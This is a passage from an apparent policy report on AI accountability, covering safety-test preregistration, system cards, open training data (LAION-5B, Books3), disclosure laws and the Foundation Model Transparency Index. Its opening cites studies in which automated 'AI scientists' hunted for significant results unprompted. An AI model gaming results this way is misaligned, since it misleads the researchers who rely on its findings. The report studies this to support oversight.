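The problem may grow as AI systems do more of the research. Thomas and colleagues cite studies in which automated "AI scientists" often searched for significant results without being told to. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recommend a central registry for all AI-generated hypotheses.

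### A survey of ten alignment papers

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, produces many of the methods that developers rely on for safety. Navaie registered a plan to have two people judge each of at least 30 alignment papers. The first batch of published judgments covers ten papers, and Navaie made them alone.

| What the paper had to contain | Papers | 95% interval |
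|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| A real discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

If a quarter of all alignment papers cited independent verification, a random sample of ten would include none that did only about 6% of the time, so the practice is probably uncommon. But ten papers are too few to tell whether 1% or 15% of the field cites it. The four papers with worst-case results were the three on attacking models and the one on robustness, where such results are the subject of the research. In a sample this small, a slightly different mix of topics would have changed that figure considerably.

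One person judged the papers, which adds uncertainty that the intervals don't include. Another reader might have set a different bar for "transparency", and Navaie also wrote the code of conduct that the survey supports. The verification measure is also harsh, because a paper had to cite an outside replication, audit or attack on its own central claim, and outsiders usually replicate a finding only after its publication. Navaie acknowledges the small sample and the single judge, and calls the figures indicative. A fairer test would look for later attempts to replicate papers that are several years old.

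The high score for limitations offers little reassurance, because authors can admit that their method might fail without estimating how often. In a separate audit of eight papers, Navaie found almost no structured records of uncertainty or numerical estimates of the remaining risk.

### What a company would have to register

Before training or testing a model, a developer that preregistered its safety tests would commit to the tests it will run, the effort its testers will make to bring out each dangerous ability, and the score that will trigger each safeguard. Safety frameworks already contain some of these thresholds, though usually in general terms.

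The second commitment, to a fixed level of testing effort, matters because a company that sets the number of attempts afterwards can choose whether safeguards are required. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a certain cyberattack at each attempt, and the company will add safeguards if the model would succeed at least once in more than half of tests. With one attempt per test, it succeeds in 5% of tests and no safeguards are required. With 20 attempts, it succeeds at least once in 64% of tests and they are. Both are honest measurements of the same model. Effort also depends on the tools the model gets, the skill of the testers, and whether they first remove its training to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already describes capability assessments as a search for "prespecified capabilities" and lists proper elicitation (the effort to bring an ability out) among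 the conditions for a valid result, and a registered plan would attach numbers to these principles.

A company is tempted to make too many attempts at a leaderboard and report the best score, but in a test for dangerous abilities it is tempted to put in too little effort, which biases the result down instead of up. A plan for a safety test therefore needs to set a minimum level of effort as well as a fixed analysis.

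*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that companies also predict, before training, how capable the model will be, and say which internal and external teams will test it and what support those teams will get. Outsiders could compare these statements with what happened after training and again at release. A large error in the prediction would show that the company did not understand what it was building.

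*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed procedure. Evaluators write down their goals, the design of the tests and the project plan, and deposit a dated copy before they collect any results. At the end they deposit a report that explains every departure from the plan. The dated copy can be private, with access for a regulator or a review board, which would suit tests whose details could help an attacker. A company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a confidential plan to prove later that it had not changed the text.

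Carro and colleagues also partly address companies registering a plan after the tests are done. If reviewers comment on the plan before testing and can insist on changes, a company that has secretly finished the tests will have to run them again on terms it did not choose. Even small changes might deter companies from registering late. A public registry that accepts any document without comment does not provide this protection.

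The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, said in 2024 that it used preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality, according to Carro and colleagues. This helps the institute's own staff, but outsiders can check a result against its plan only if they can see both. Commercial tools are at an earlier stage. One project that helps evaluators fix their criteria in advance had only just begun its first pilot conversation, with a European auditing foundation, by late August 2026, according to its Manifund funding page, *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*.

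### How completely system cards report tests

Without registered plans, outsiders have to rely on system cards. Carro and colleagues looked at recent cards from some of the largest developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They found very little about why the company had chosen the benchmarks it reported, whether it had run others, why it had tested some behaviours and not others, or whether the test questions had appeared in the training data. Developers usually chose benchmarks because they were popular.

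Smaller developers report less. In a sample of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found each kind of technical information in more than 90%, but often found a given kind of safety-critical information in fewer than half. It also found that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 had detailed safety sections covering attacks by outside testers, biological risks and deception. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined documentation for models whose parameters anyone can download. It found that developers often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or any failure they had seen. The amount of safety information depended on the developer and was unrelated to the number of downloads.

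These studies measure what a card contains, not the quality of the testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system for summarising how well developers and benchmark makers report their evaluations. It warns that a high completeness score reflects good documentation, but a developer could present it as proof of good testing. Such studies also cannot count the tests that a company ran but left out. A card that describes five tests in full looks the same whether the company ran five or 50. A registered plan would give readers a list of planned tests to compare with the card, as the FDA's records did for drug trials.

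### Exploration, speed and changing models

Critics of preregistration object that some of the most important findings about AI were surprises. A tester who is trying to break a model follows whatever looks promising, so can't list the discoveries in advance. Vaccaro replies that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory, as do Carro and colleagues. For safety, this reply works when unplanned testing uncovers a dangerous ability, because the danger is real whether or not anyone predicted it, and the developer should act on it. The label is not enough when the testing uncovers nothing, because readers then need to know how hard the testers looked. The company can preregister the number of testers, hours and attempts without knowing what the testers will find.

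Lack of time is a more serious obstacle. A developer may have only days between finishing a model and releasing it, and Carro and colleagues accept that their full procedure does not suit very short timelines. They add that planning early saves time later, because a team may otherwise discover halfway through that it has too little data. A company that runs the same hacking test on every new model can also register the plan once and then record only the changes. A company has the most reason to accept a convenient result when it is rushed, so waiving the plan whenever time is short would remove it when it is most useful.

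Models also change during testing. A developer may test a version, find a fault, retrain the model and test again, perhaps dozens of times, so a plan that named one fixed version would soon be out of date. Carro and colleagues suggest that developers specify in advance which tests will guide development and which they will keep for the finished model. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, shows how this can work on a small scale. Its developers fixed the final test data, the scoring rules and the stopping conditions, limited how many times they could modify the system, and recorded every failed attempt. After seeing the final data, they could not tune a new version on it and present the next score as independent evidence.

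All these replies allow researchers to depart from a plan if they explain why. This makes preregistration practical, but someone has to read the explanation and compare the plan with the report. The COMPare project showed that leading medical journals rarely did so, even though the plans were public. If only the developer could read the plan, no outsider could make the comparison.

Preregistration is most credible when a test is hard to repeat in secret, as with safety studies that recruit people. These studies compare, for example, how well novices plan a laboratory procedure using a model with how well they do using only an internet search. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for randomised studies of AI, drawing partly on open-science standards. A developer that wanted to preregister only one kind of test at first could choose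 studies with human participants, since a false registration date would be harder to hide there than in a test run entirely on a computer.

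## Open training data: what outsiders found and how developers responded

The training data of a finished model is fixed, whereas a company can rerun a safety test until it likes the score. If the company publishes the data, outsiders can search it for illegal images, private records, pirated books, or the questions that the company later used to test the model. Few developers do this, so most of the evidence comes from a handful of cases and from the short descriptions of training data that companies have begun to post because the law now requires them.

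### What a developer can open

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do with it | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, also called weights | Run, test and modify the model | Any list of what went into it |
| Code | See how the developer filtered the data and trained the model | A way to check whether the filters worked |
| Training data | Search for a particular text or image, and count what is there | Proof that the developer used this version |
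| Training records, such as logs and half-trained versions of the model | Reconstruct the run and see when the model picked something up | Usually the money to repeat the run |

An auditor who has only a model's parameters can wrongly conclude that a text was in the training data, or that it wasn't. Suppose a novelist downloads a model's parameters and tests whether it was trained on her book by asking it to continue one of her pages. If it fails, the book may still have been in the data, because even deliberate attempts to extract training text recover only part of it. A correct continuation doesn't prove that the book was included, either. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models completed passages word for word although the passages were not in their training data, apparently by stitching fragments together.

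Many "open source" releases stop at this point, and many also lack a proper open licence. White and colleagues cite a count in which 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence. Other producers attach conditions, as Meta did when it called its Llama models open source but required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1, but little is known about which data gave it its skill in mathematics and coding. Even releases that meet the 2024 definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, which approves software licences, need only include a detailed description of the training data, not the data itself.

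A few developers release nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its parameters, code, training data and intermediate versions. It also offers a tool that shows a model's answer alongside passages in the training data that match it word for word. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with scripts that let others rebuild its training data. They had removed pages from websites whose owners told AI crawlers to stay away after the pages were collected. These models show that a developer can build a useful language model in the open, but not that a frontier developer could afford to, since they were built by non-profits and public institutions and are much weaker than the best commercial models.

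### LAION-5B

In March 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION had filtered the links for illegal content and published a description of its filters.

The filters missed some images of child sexual abuse. In September 2023 a researcher who had noticed suspicious keywords in the captions of a public dataset tipped off David Thiel, the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel searched LAION-5B with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Nobody on the team had to view the material, and the researchers reported what they found to child-protection organisations, the observatory explained in *Investigation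 Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, calling the step temporary (LAION, 2023). According to LAION (2024), it then obtained 16.2 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations, one British and one Canadian, and more from Thiel. It compared these with fingerprints of the dataset's images that it had computed in early 2023 for an unrelated security study, so it never had to open a suspect link. It removed 2,236 suspect links, including the 1,008, and released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links on 30 August 2024. LAION also deleted tens of millions of harmless links so that comparing the old and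 new versions would not reveal the illegal ones, but anyone with an old copy can still use the comparison to clean it.

Openness had a disciplining effect on LAION, which corrected its data and adopted a better method because an outsider could search what it had published. But the correction was incomplete. LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound, but the figure covers only images that its partners already knew about. LAION also used fingerprints that match only identical files, while PhotoDNA can recognise a resized copy. The 3,114 fingerprints that Thiel supplied produced only 1,714 matches.

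LAION also could not recall what others had already made from the data. The Stanford report recommended that distributors withdraw models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face only around the time of the reissue, as PetaPixel reported in *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

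LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or longer. The complaint is fair, because researchers who find a security flaw normally first warn the people who can fix it. But LAION could have run the same check before releasing LAION-5B. The dataset had been open to everybody for 21 months when the findings were published, and finding the problem still took someone with the right software and a reason to look.

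A single case can show that open data permits correction, but not how often correction happens, because nobody has counted the faulty datasets that no one has searched or the reports that developers ignored. This case also gives an unfair picture of who has the problem. Fortune reported that Thiel scanned only LAION's dataset. Companies that collect images from the same web may hold the same links, but outsiders can't search their private collections, so LAION got the bad publicity partly because its dataset was public.

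### Books3

Developers who disclose their text datasets face a different risk. In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser posted Books3 online, the text of about 197,000 books from a pirate library called Bibliotik. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, included it in the Pile, a free collection of text for training language models, and explained in an accompanying paper where the books came from. Meta's February 2023 paper on the first Llama model also named Books3 as a source of training data.

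In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta. Their complaint used Meta's paper and then EleutherAI's to trace the training data to Bibliotik, so its central allegation came from the two groups' own documentation. In August the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that he had identified more than 170,000 of the books, and writers could soon search for their own names. The same month, a Danish anti-piracy group persuaded the main copy's host to remove it.

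Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, after the company acknowledged training on the Pile. The documents Anthropic had to hand over in the lawsuit revealed much more. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded Books3 and then more than seven million copies of books from two larger pirate libraries. He ruled that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book for roughly 480,000 books.

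Alsup had restricted the class action to the two larger libraries, which Anthropic had not publicly disclosed, so the payment was not for Books3. The open dataset helped the authors bring a case, and the court's powers then brought the other libraries to light. Disclosure did not always lead to a payment. Meta defeated the authors' main claim in June 2025, when another judge found that they had not shown harm to the market for their books. Secrecy did not prevent lawsuits either. Authors sued OpenAI in 2023 even though it had identified the book collections behind its GPT-3 model only as "Books1" and "Books2".

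Developers still seem to have learned from Books3 to disclose less about their data. In its Llama 2 paper, Meta described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. But the paper appeared within days of the authors' lawsuit, so Meta had probably decided on the wording earlier, and its competitors were already disclosing less. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, wrote in 2025 that copyright lawsuits had done little to change where companies get their data but had drastically reduced what they disclose. If she is right, outsiders now learn less about training data, and openness has done little to discipline developers.

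Some developers did change how they sourced training data. In June 2025, EleutherAI and several partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed or public-domain text. According to Alsup's ruling, Anthropic had turned to buying and scanning printed books, partly for legal reasons, before the authors sued. The prospect of liability probably prompted Anthropic's change, which did not depend on the company publishing anything.

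### Matching the disclosure to the goal

Lawmakers have tried to make developers describe their training data. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of its datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, whether it includes personal information, and when the developer collected it. The EU's AI Act also requires a summary, on a template the European Commission issued in July 2025.

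Shen and colleagues find three gaps in such laws. In the specification gap, the disclosure that a law requires is too thin for the law's purpose. In the enforcement gap, nobody makes companies disclose, or checks what they disclose. In the impact gap, companies publish accurate information and carry on as before. To explain the specification gap, Shen and colleagues sort disclosures into levels:

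| Level | What outsiders receive | A goal it can serve |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, types of source, filtering, and whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material | Choosing a product whose maker avoids personal data |
| 1b. Supply-chain information | How the developer collected the data, under which licences, and who labelled it | Choosing a product whose maker pays data workers fairly |
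| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a given item is in the data | Finding out whether the data includes one's own book or name |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or a sample | Judging whether the data represents a population, if the sample is large and random |
| 2c. Full access | All of it | Searching for faults that nobody knew to ask about |

Copyright is a good example of the mismatch. Under AB 2013, a developer must state whether its datasets include anything protected by copyright. But copyright applies as soon as someone creates a work, so nearly every large collection of web pages includes protected material, and an illustrator who reads "yes" learns nothing about her own drawings. To find out whether they were included, she needs membership access (level 2a). Shen and colleagues found no law that requires it, and the California and EU rules require only level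 1.

With membership access, a search for an exact sentence will miss a translation, a paraphrase or a copy with typos, so somebody has to decide how close a match counts as a "yes". The illustrator also can't tell whether a "no" is true unless an inspector can see the data. Even a truthful "yes" would not establish that the developer owes her anything, because the courts may decide that the training was fair use.

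Some politicians want to go further. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) quotes a European Parliament report that calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training. A Californian bill, AB 412, would also make developers identify such works. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the information needed often does not exist. This objection is strong against a complete list, since no register names the owners of billions of web pages, but weaker against membership access, where the owner supplies the work and the developer only has to search for it.

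The same level of access might have exposed the problem in LAION-5B without anyone publishing the links. A child-protection organisation could send a company its list of image fingerprints and ask how many match. This would suit developers with private image collections, if an independent inspector ran the search. A fingerprint search would not have produced the original tip, which came from a person reading the captions.

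### A small fine and a large lawsuit

AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. California's attorney general would probably have to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A company deciding how much to disclose has to weigh those penalties against the risk of a copyright suit.

At $2,500 per violation, a company would need 600,000 violations to owe the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay. If a court counted one violation for every day that a company's summary was missing, a year without one would cost $912,500. If an honest summary raised the company's chance of a $1.5 billion settlement by just one percentage point, the expected cost would be $15 million, about 16 times as much. Under these assumptions, a company with pirated books in its data would lose less by paying the fine than by publishing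 an honest summary.

In practice, the comparison is less lopsided, for two reasons. Californian courts have sometimes counted a violation for each customer or each misleading communication, so a company whose chatbot has a million users in the state could face a very large penalty. Paying a fine for not disclosing also doesn't protect the company from a later copyright suit. Still, a vague summary is safer than none, because it gives the state less to complain about and plaintiffs little to use. Companies therefore have an incentive to comply in form only.

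Private lawsuits are unlikely to correct this. As Shen and colleagues explain, a writer who sues under the Unfair Competition Law has to show that she lost money because the company failed to disclose, not because it copied her work, and she can't collect civil penalties. She would do better to sue for copyright infringement. They recommend that disclosure laws name one responsible agency, fund it properly, and scale penalties to the size of the violation.

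The EU comes closer to this. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be €600 million, large enough to weigh against the risk of a lawsuit. But a fine for nondisclosure doesn't reduce the damages a company could owe for the copying it discloses. A legislature could limit damages for past copying that a company discloses voluntarily, though copyright owners would have reason to object.

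### What companies published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted summaries by 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. OpenAI's short summary lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data generated by other AI systems. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to the Gemini chatbot, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Shen and colleagues judged Anthropic's summary the most detailed of the three because it tried to cover every topic and explained some of the data processing. They thought none of the summaries was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

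The wording of the law makes this easy. The original bill would have required "a description" of the datasets. After industry groups objected, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and allowed companies to give sizes as general ranges.

xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued California on 29 December 2025 to block the law. It argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret and that the state was unconstitutionally compelling it to speak. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could make use of the summaries. He also thought that xAI might still be able to prove, with more evidence, that they have limited value for important decisions.

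The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on 18 November. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). One judge asked California's lawyers where the state's power to demand information would end. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling could undo other AI transparency laws.

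Meanwhile, xAI has published its own summary, which also names only broad categories. Campaigners at S.T.O.P. (2026) told the court that xAI had done so without apparent harm to its business. This weakens the argument that the law, as companies now apply it, exposes trade secrets, but only because the summaries reveal so little. A summary detailed enough to help the illustrator would also reveal more to rivals.

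California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law. In October 2026, Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* still described enforcement through the Unfair Competition Law as possible.

The European template requires more, including a list of the most heavily scraped web domains, which might reveal a pirate site but would not identify individual books. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but Tech Policy Press found no summaries that followed the template from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Some companies had published only a paragraph or two on training data in other documents. Models already on the European market at that date have until August 2027, but this doesn't excuse the lack of summaries for newer models. The makers of Apertus have published a summary with far less money. The Commission could not fine companies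 until August 2026, so large developers risked little by waiting during the first year.

### Why accurate summaries might change nothing

Better enforcement would still leave the impact gap. Shen and colleagues expect the usual obstacles to disclosure to apply to training data too. Most developers train on as much of the web as they can get. If every model that writes good news stories has learned from copyrighted journalism, a reader who objects can only stop using such models. Companies can also relabel or reprocess their data, or list thousands of sources in no useful order, instead of using less sensitive material.

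Shen and colleagues judged the Californian summaries in January 2026, when the law had only just taken effect, so their verdict covers the documents and not the companies' conduct. To measure a change in conduct, researchers would need to know what companies collected before and after the law, which a high-level summary doesn't show. The mining and pollution studies could detect an effect because someone outside the firm was already counting injuries or sampling rivers.

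Shen and colleagues propose writing disclosures for experts such as journalists and academics. Thiel and Reisner were experts of this kind, but they worked from the training data itself, which neither California nor the EU requires companies to provide.

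## Public scores and published audits: did the named companies change?

Outsiders can test many AI products without seeing the training data, by paying to use them. If they name the companies when they publish the results and repeat the test a year later, they can measure whether the products improved. These tests give direct evidence about conduct, which the training-data summaries could not provide. Others score companies on how much they disclose, or check whether employers have posted a legally required audit. Those scores can rise or fall even if nobody changes how they build or use AI.

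### Gender Shades and the second test

In May 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that label a photographed face as male or female. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++, sold access to other firms, which built the services into their own software. Some standard collections of test photographs contained few women or hardly anyone with dark skin, so the researchers assembled a new one from pictures of members of parliament, of whom 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. All three services made few mistakes on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women.

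The two researchers sent their study, *Gender Shades*, to the companies on 19 December 2017. The copy gave a publication date but did not name the companies. *The New York Times* named the three companies on 9 February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). In the table, the gap is a service's error rate for the group it misjudged most often minus its rate for the group it misjudged least often.

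| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

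All three named companies had released new versions, and darker-skinned women benefited most. IBM released first, 66 days after the December notice and two weeks after the newspaper article. A company can hardly rebuild and release a product like this in two weeks, so IBM probably began work when it learned the results were coming out. Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days.

This is the best evidence so far that published results can change an AI product, but it compares only five companies. If naming made no difference and the companies were otherwise alike, the three named ones would still have had the three lowest error rates one time in ten. The companies also differed in other ways. Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, and Amazon because police forces were using its software.

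Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it is also unknown whether they improved. Amazon might have started with a gap of 50 points and cut it by as much as IBM did. The mining and pollution studies could subtract the trend among firms outside the law, but that can't be done here without 2017 scores for Amazon and Kairos. Face analysis was improving generally at the time, and the named companies may have made some of their progress in the seven months between the first test and the December notice, before they heard about the study.

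The companies could not have trained their software on the test photographs, because the researchers had not shared them, but they could have built a similar collection from the published description and tuned their products to it. A later study of 189 face-recognition programs by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests that the improvement did not extend to every related task. When used to check whether two photographs showed the same person, these programs wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the program.

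IBM's own figures show why the second test had to come from outside. The company reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Both figures may be accurate, but a customer whose software accepts every answer would get an error rate closer to 17%.

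Several things made a response likely. The researchers needed no cooperation from the companies, they measured all three the same way, and naming competitors together meant that each could lose customers to the others. IBM and Microsoft attributed their progress largely to more varied training data, and the better results for women with darker skin also lowered the overall error rate, which was good for business. Many safety measures for frontier models have no such commercial benefit.

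Fixing the error rate also did not settle whether companies should sell the technology to the police. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon restricted or stopped such sales in June 2020, during the racial-justice protests in the United States. Civil-rights groups and legislators had been citing *Gender Shades* in letters for some time, so the study may have contributed, but the companies acted only once political pressure was much greater.

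### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on what they disclose about their main foundation model, a large model that other software can build on. Researchers from Stanford and other American universities have published it three times since October 2023. The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the first two editions, 32 covered the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, 33 covered the model itself, including its risks, and 35 covered its distribution and use. Two researchers score every answer separately and settle their disagreements, and the companies can then contest the result.

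A company earns the point for an indicator by disclosing the information, whatever it shows. One indicator asked whether the developer discloses what it pays the people who label its data. A developer that disclosed low pay would score higher on this indicator than one that paid well but didn't disclose it. A company could therefore score 100 while behaving recklessly, as long as it fully disclosed what it was doing.

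*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers' average score rose from 37 to 58 in six months. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information on ten developers. For the second round they asked developers to write their own reports, and 14 of the 19 they contacted did so. Developers released previously undisclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44, and some of that smaller rise probably came from the new method, because companies know where to find their own documents.

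The index led companies to disclose new information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its first report card for its Jurassic-2 model during the process, and its score rose from 25 in 2023 to 75. Both scores were for Jurassic-2, which AI21 Labs had finished building before it received either one, so the increase reflects a change in what the company said about the model, not in how it built it. OpenAI's score for GPT-4 rose by one point because the company explained that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text due to the tool's inaccuracy.

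Bommasani and colleagues also applied the logic of the *Gender Shades* follow-up to their own index. If a public score pushes a company towards openness, developers scored in the first edition should do better than newcomers. The returning developers averaged 58.5 and the six newcomers 57.5, a negligible difference. This gives no support to the idea that a past score, as distinct from a direct request for information, made companies more open. The index may still have had an effect, because the newcomers had also seen the first edition and knew what the researchers would ask. Four of the newcomers also released their models' parameters, and developers that do so tend to score higher.

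Interviews can show more about why companies respond. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's study of an older index that ranked 26 technology and telecoms companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and concluded that the index had clear influence. People who work on an index or answer to one may overrate its importance, but they can describe what happened inside the company. Some AI developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. Others said they told their customers much more than they could publish. If so, a low public score understates what the buyers know.

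### Why the average fell in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average score of 41, down 17 points in a year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, presented this as a decline across the industry but noted that the criteria had changed. The table gives the scores of the nine companies assessed in both years.

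| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Average of the nine | | 55 | 49 |

These nine fell by only six points on average. Nearly two-thirds of the fall in the overall average came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The 2024 average included the partnership behind the open coding model StarCoder, which had that year's top score of 85 points but was absent in 2025. The 2025 average included DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and those four averaged less than 22.

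The questions had also become harder. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that disclosed as much as before could easily lose six points through such changes. To find out how much of the fall is due to the questions, someone would have to score the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators.

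The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Ten companies refused or did not reply, and the researchers left them out. One of the ten said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The researchers wrote the reports for six other companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, using public information.

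Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. This is partly because a company can reveal things in its report that no search would find, and partly because companies that decline to write one tend to be more secretive anyway. On six indicators where the evidence has to be public, such as whether anyone can download the model, the first group scored 4.6 and the second 3.5. This smaller gap suggests that much of the overall difference comes from reporting itself. Even correspondence about draft scores raised the final average by almost ten points.

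The differences between companies are better evidence than the average, since all the companies faced the same new questions. IBM and Meta had nearly the same score in 2024, and both wrote their own reports in 2025. IBM then gained 31 points and Meta lost 29. Harder questions cannot easily explain such large moves in opposite directions. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history, and it was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for others to replicate it. IBM may also have taken the most care over its report, as almost all its answers follow the format of the examples the researchers supplied.

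Better still are cases in which a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed before:

- AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data, the computing power it used and its carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave none of them.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft as the owner of the computers that trained its model, and had explained in some detail how it enforced its rules on misuse. In 2025 it no longer named the provider and said much less about enforcement.
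- Meta had described the kinds of harmful request that Llama 2 should refuse. It made no such statement for Llama 4 and published no technical report on that model.

These are real reductions in what outsiders know, and changes to the questions cannot explain them. But Wan and colleagues offer them as examples, not as a full count of what companies added or withdrew, so the examples cannot show whether disclosure fell overall. Anyone could download Mistral's main model in 2024, but not its main model in 2025, so its lower score partly reflects a change in the company's conduct, in this case how it chose to release a product.

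Wan and colleagues expected scores to rise in 2026 because of the EU's new duty to summarise training data. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December, so the prediction remains untested.

### Why the largest developers score alike

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46 in 2025, well above xAI and Midjourney (both 14) and far below IBM. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest instead that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one.

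Companies disclosed more when their buyers could use the information, as the theory of disclosure would predict. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask where the data came from. It also has a contract to bargain with, while someone using a free chatbot has neither the reason nor the contract.

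This explanation is still a guess about motives, and Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39. Fear of a low rank also did not stop Meta from losing almost half its score. The largest developers may have more to hide from competitors and courts. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points for the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. Google declined to say how much computing power it had used because the figure, combined with other details, might help others reverse-engineer its methods. But IBM earned all 34 points, so a company can disclose this information and stay in business.

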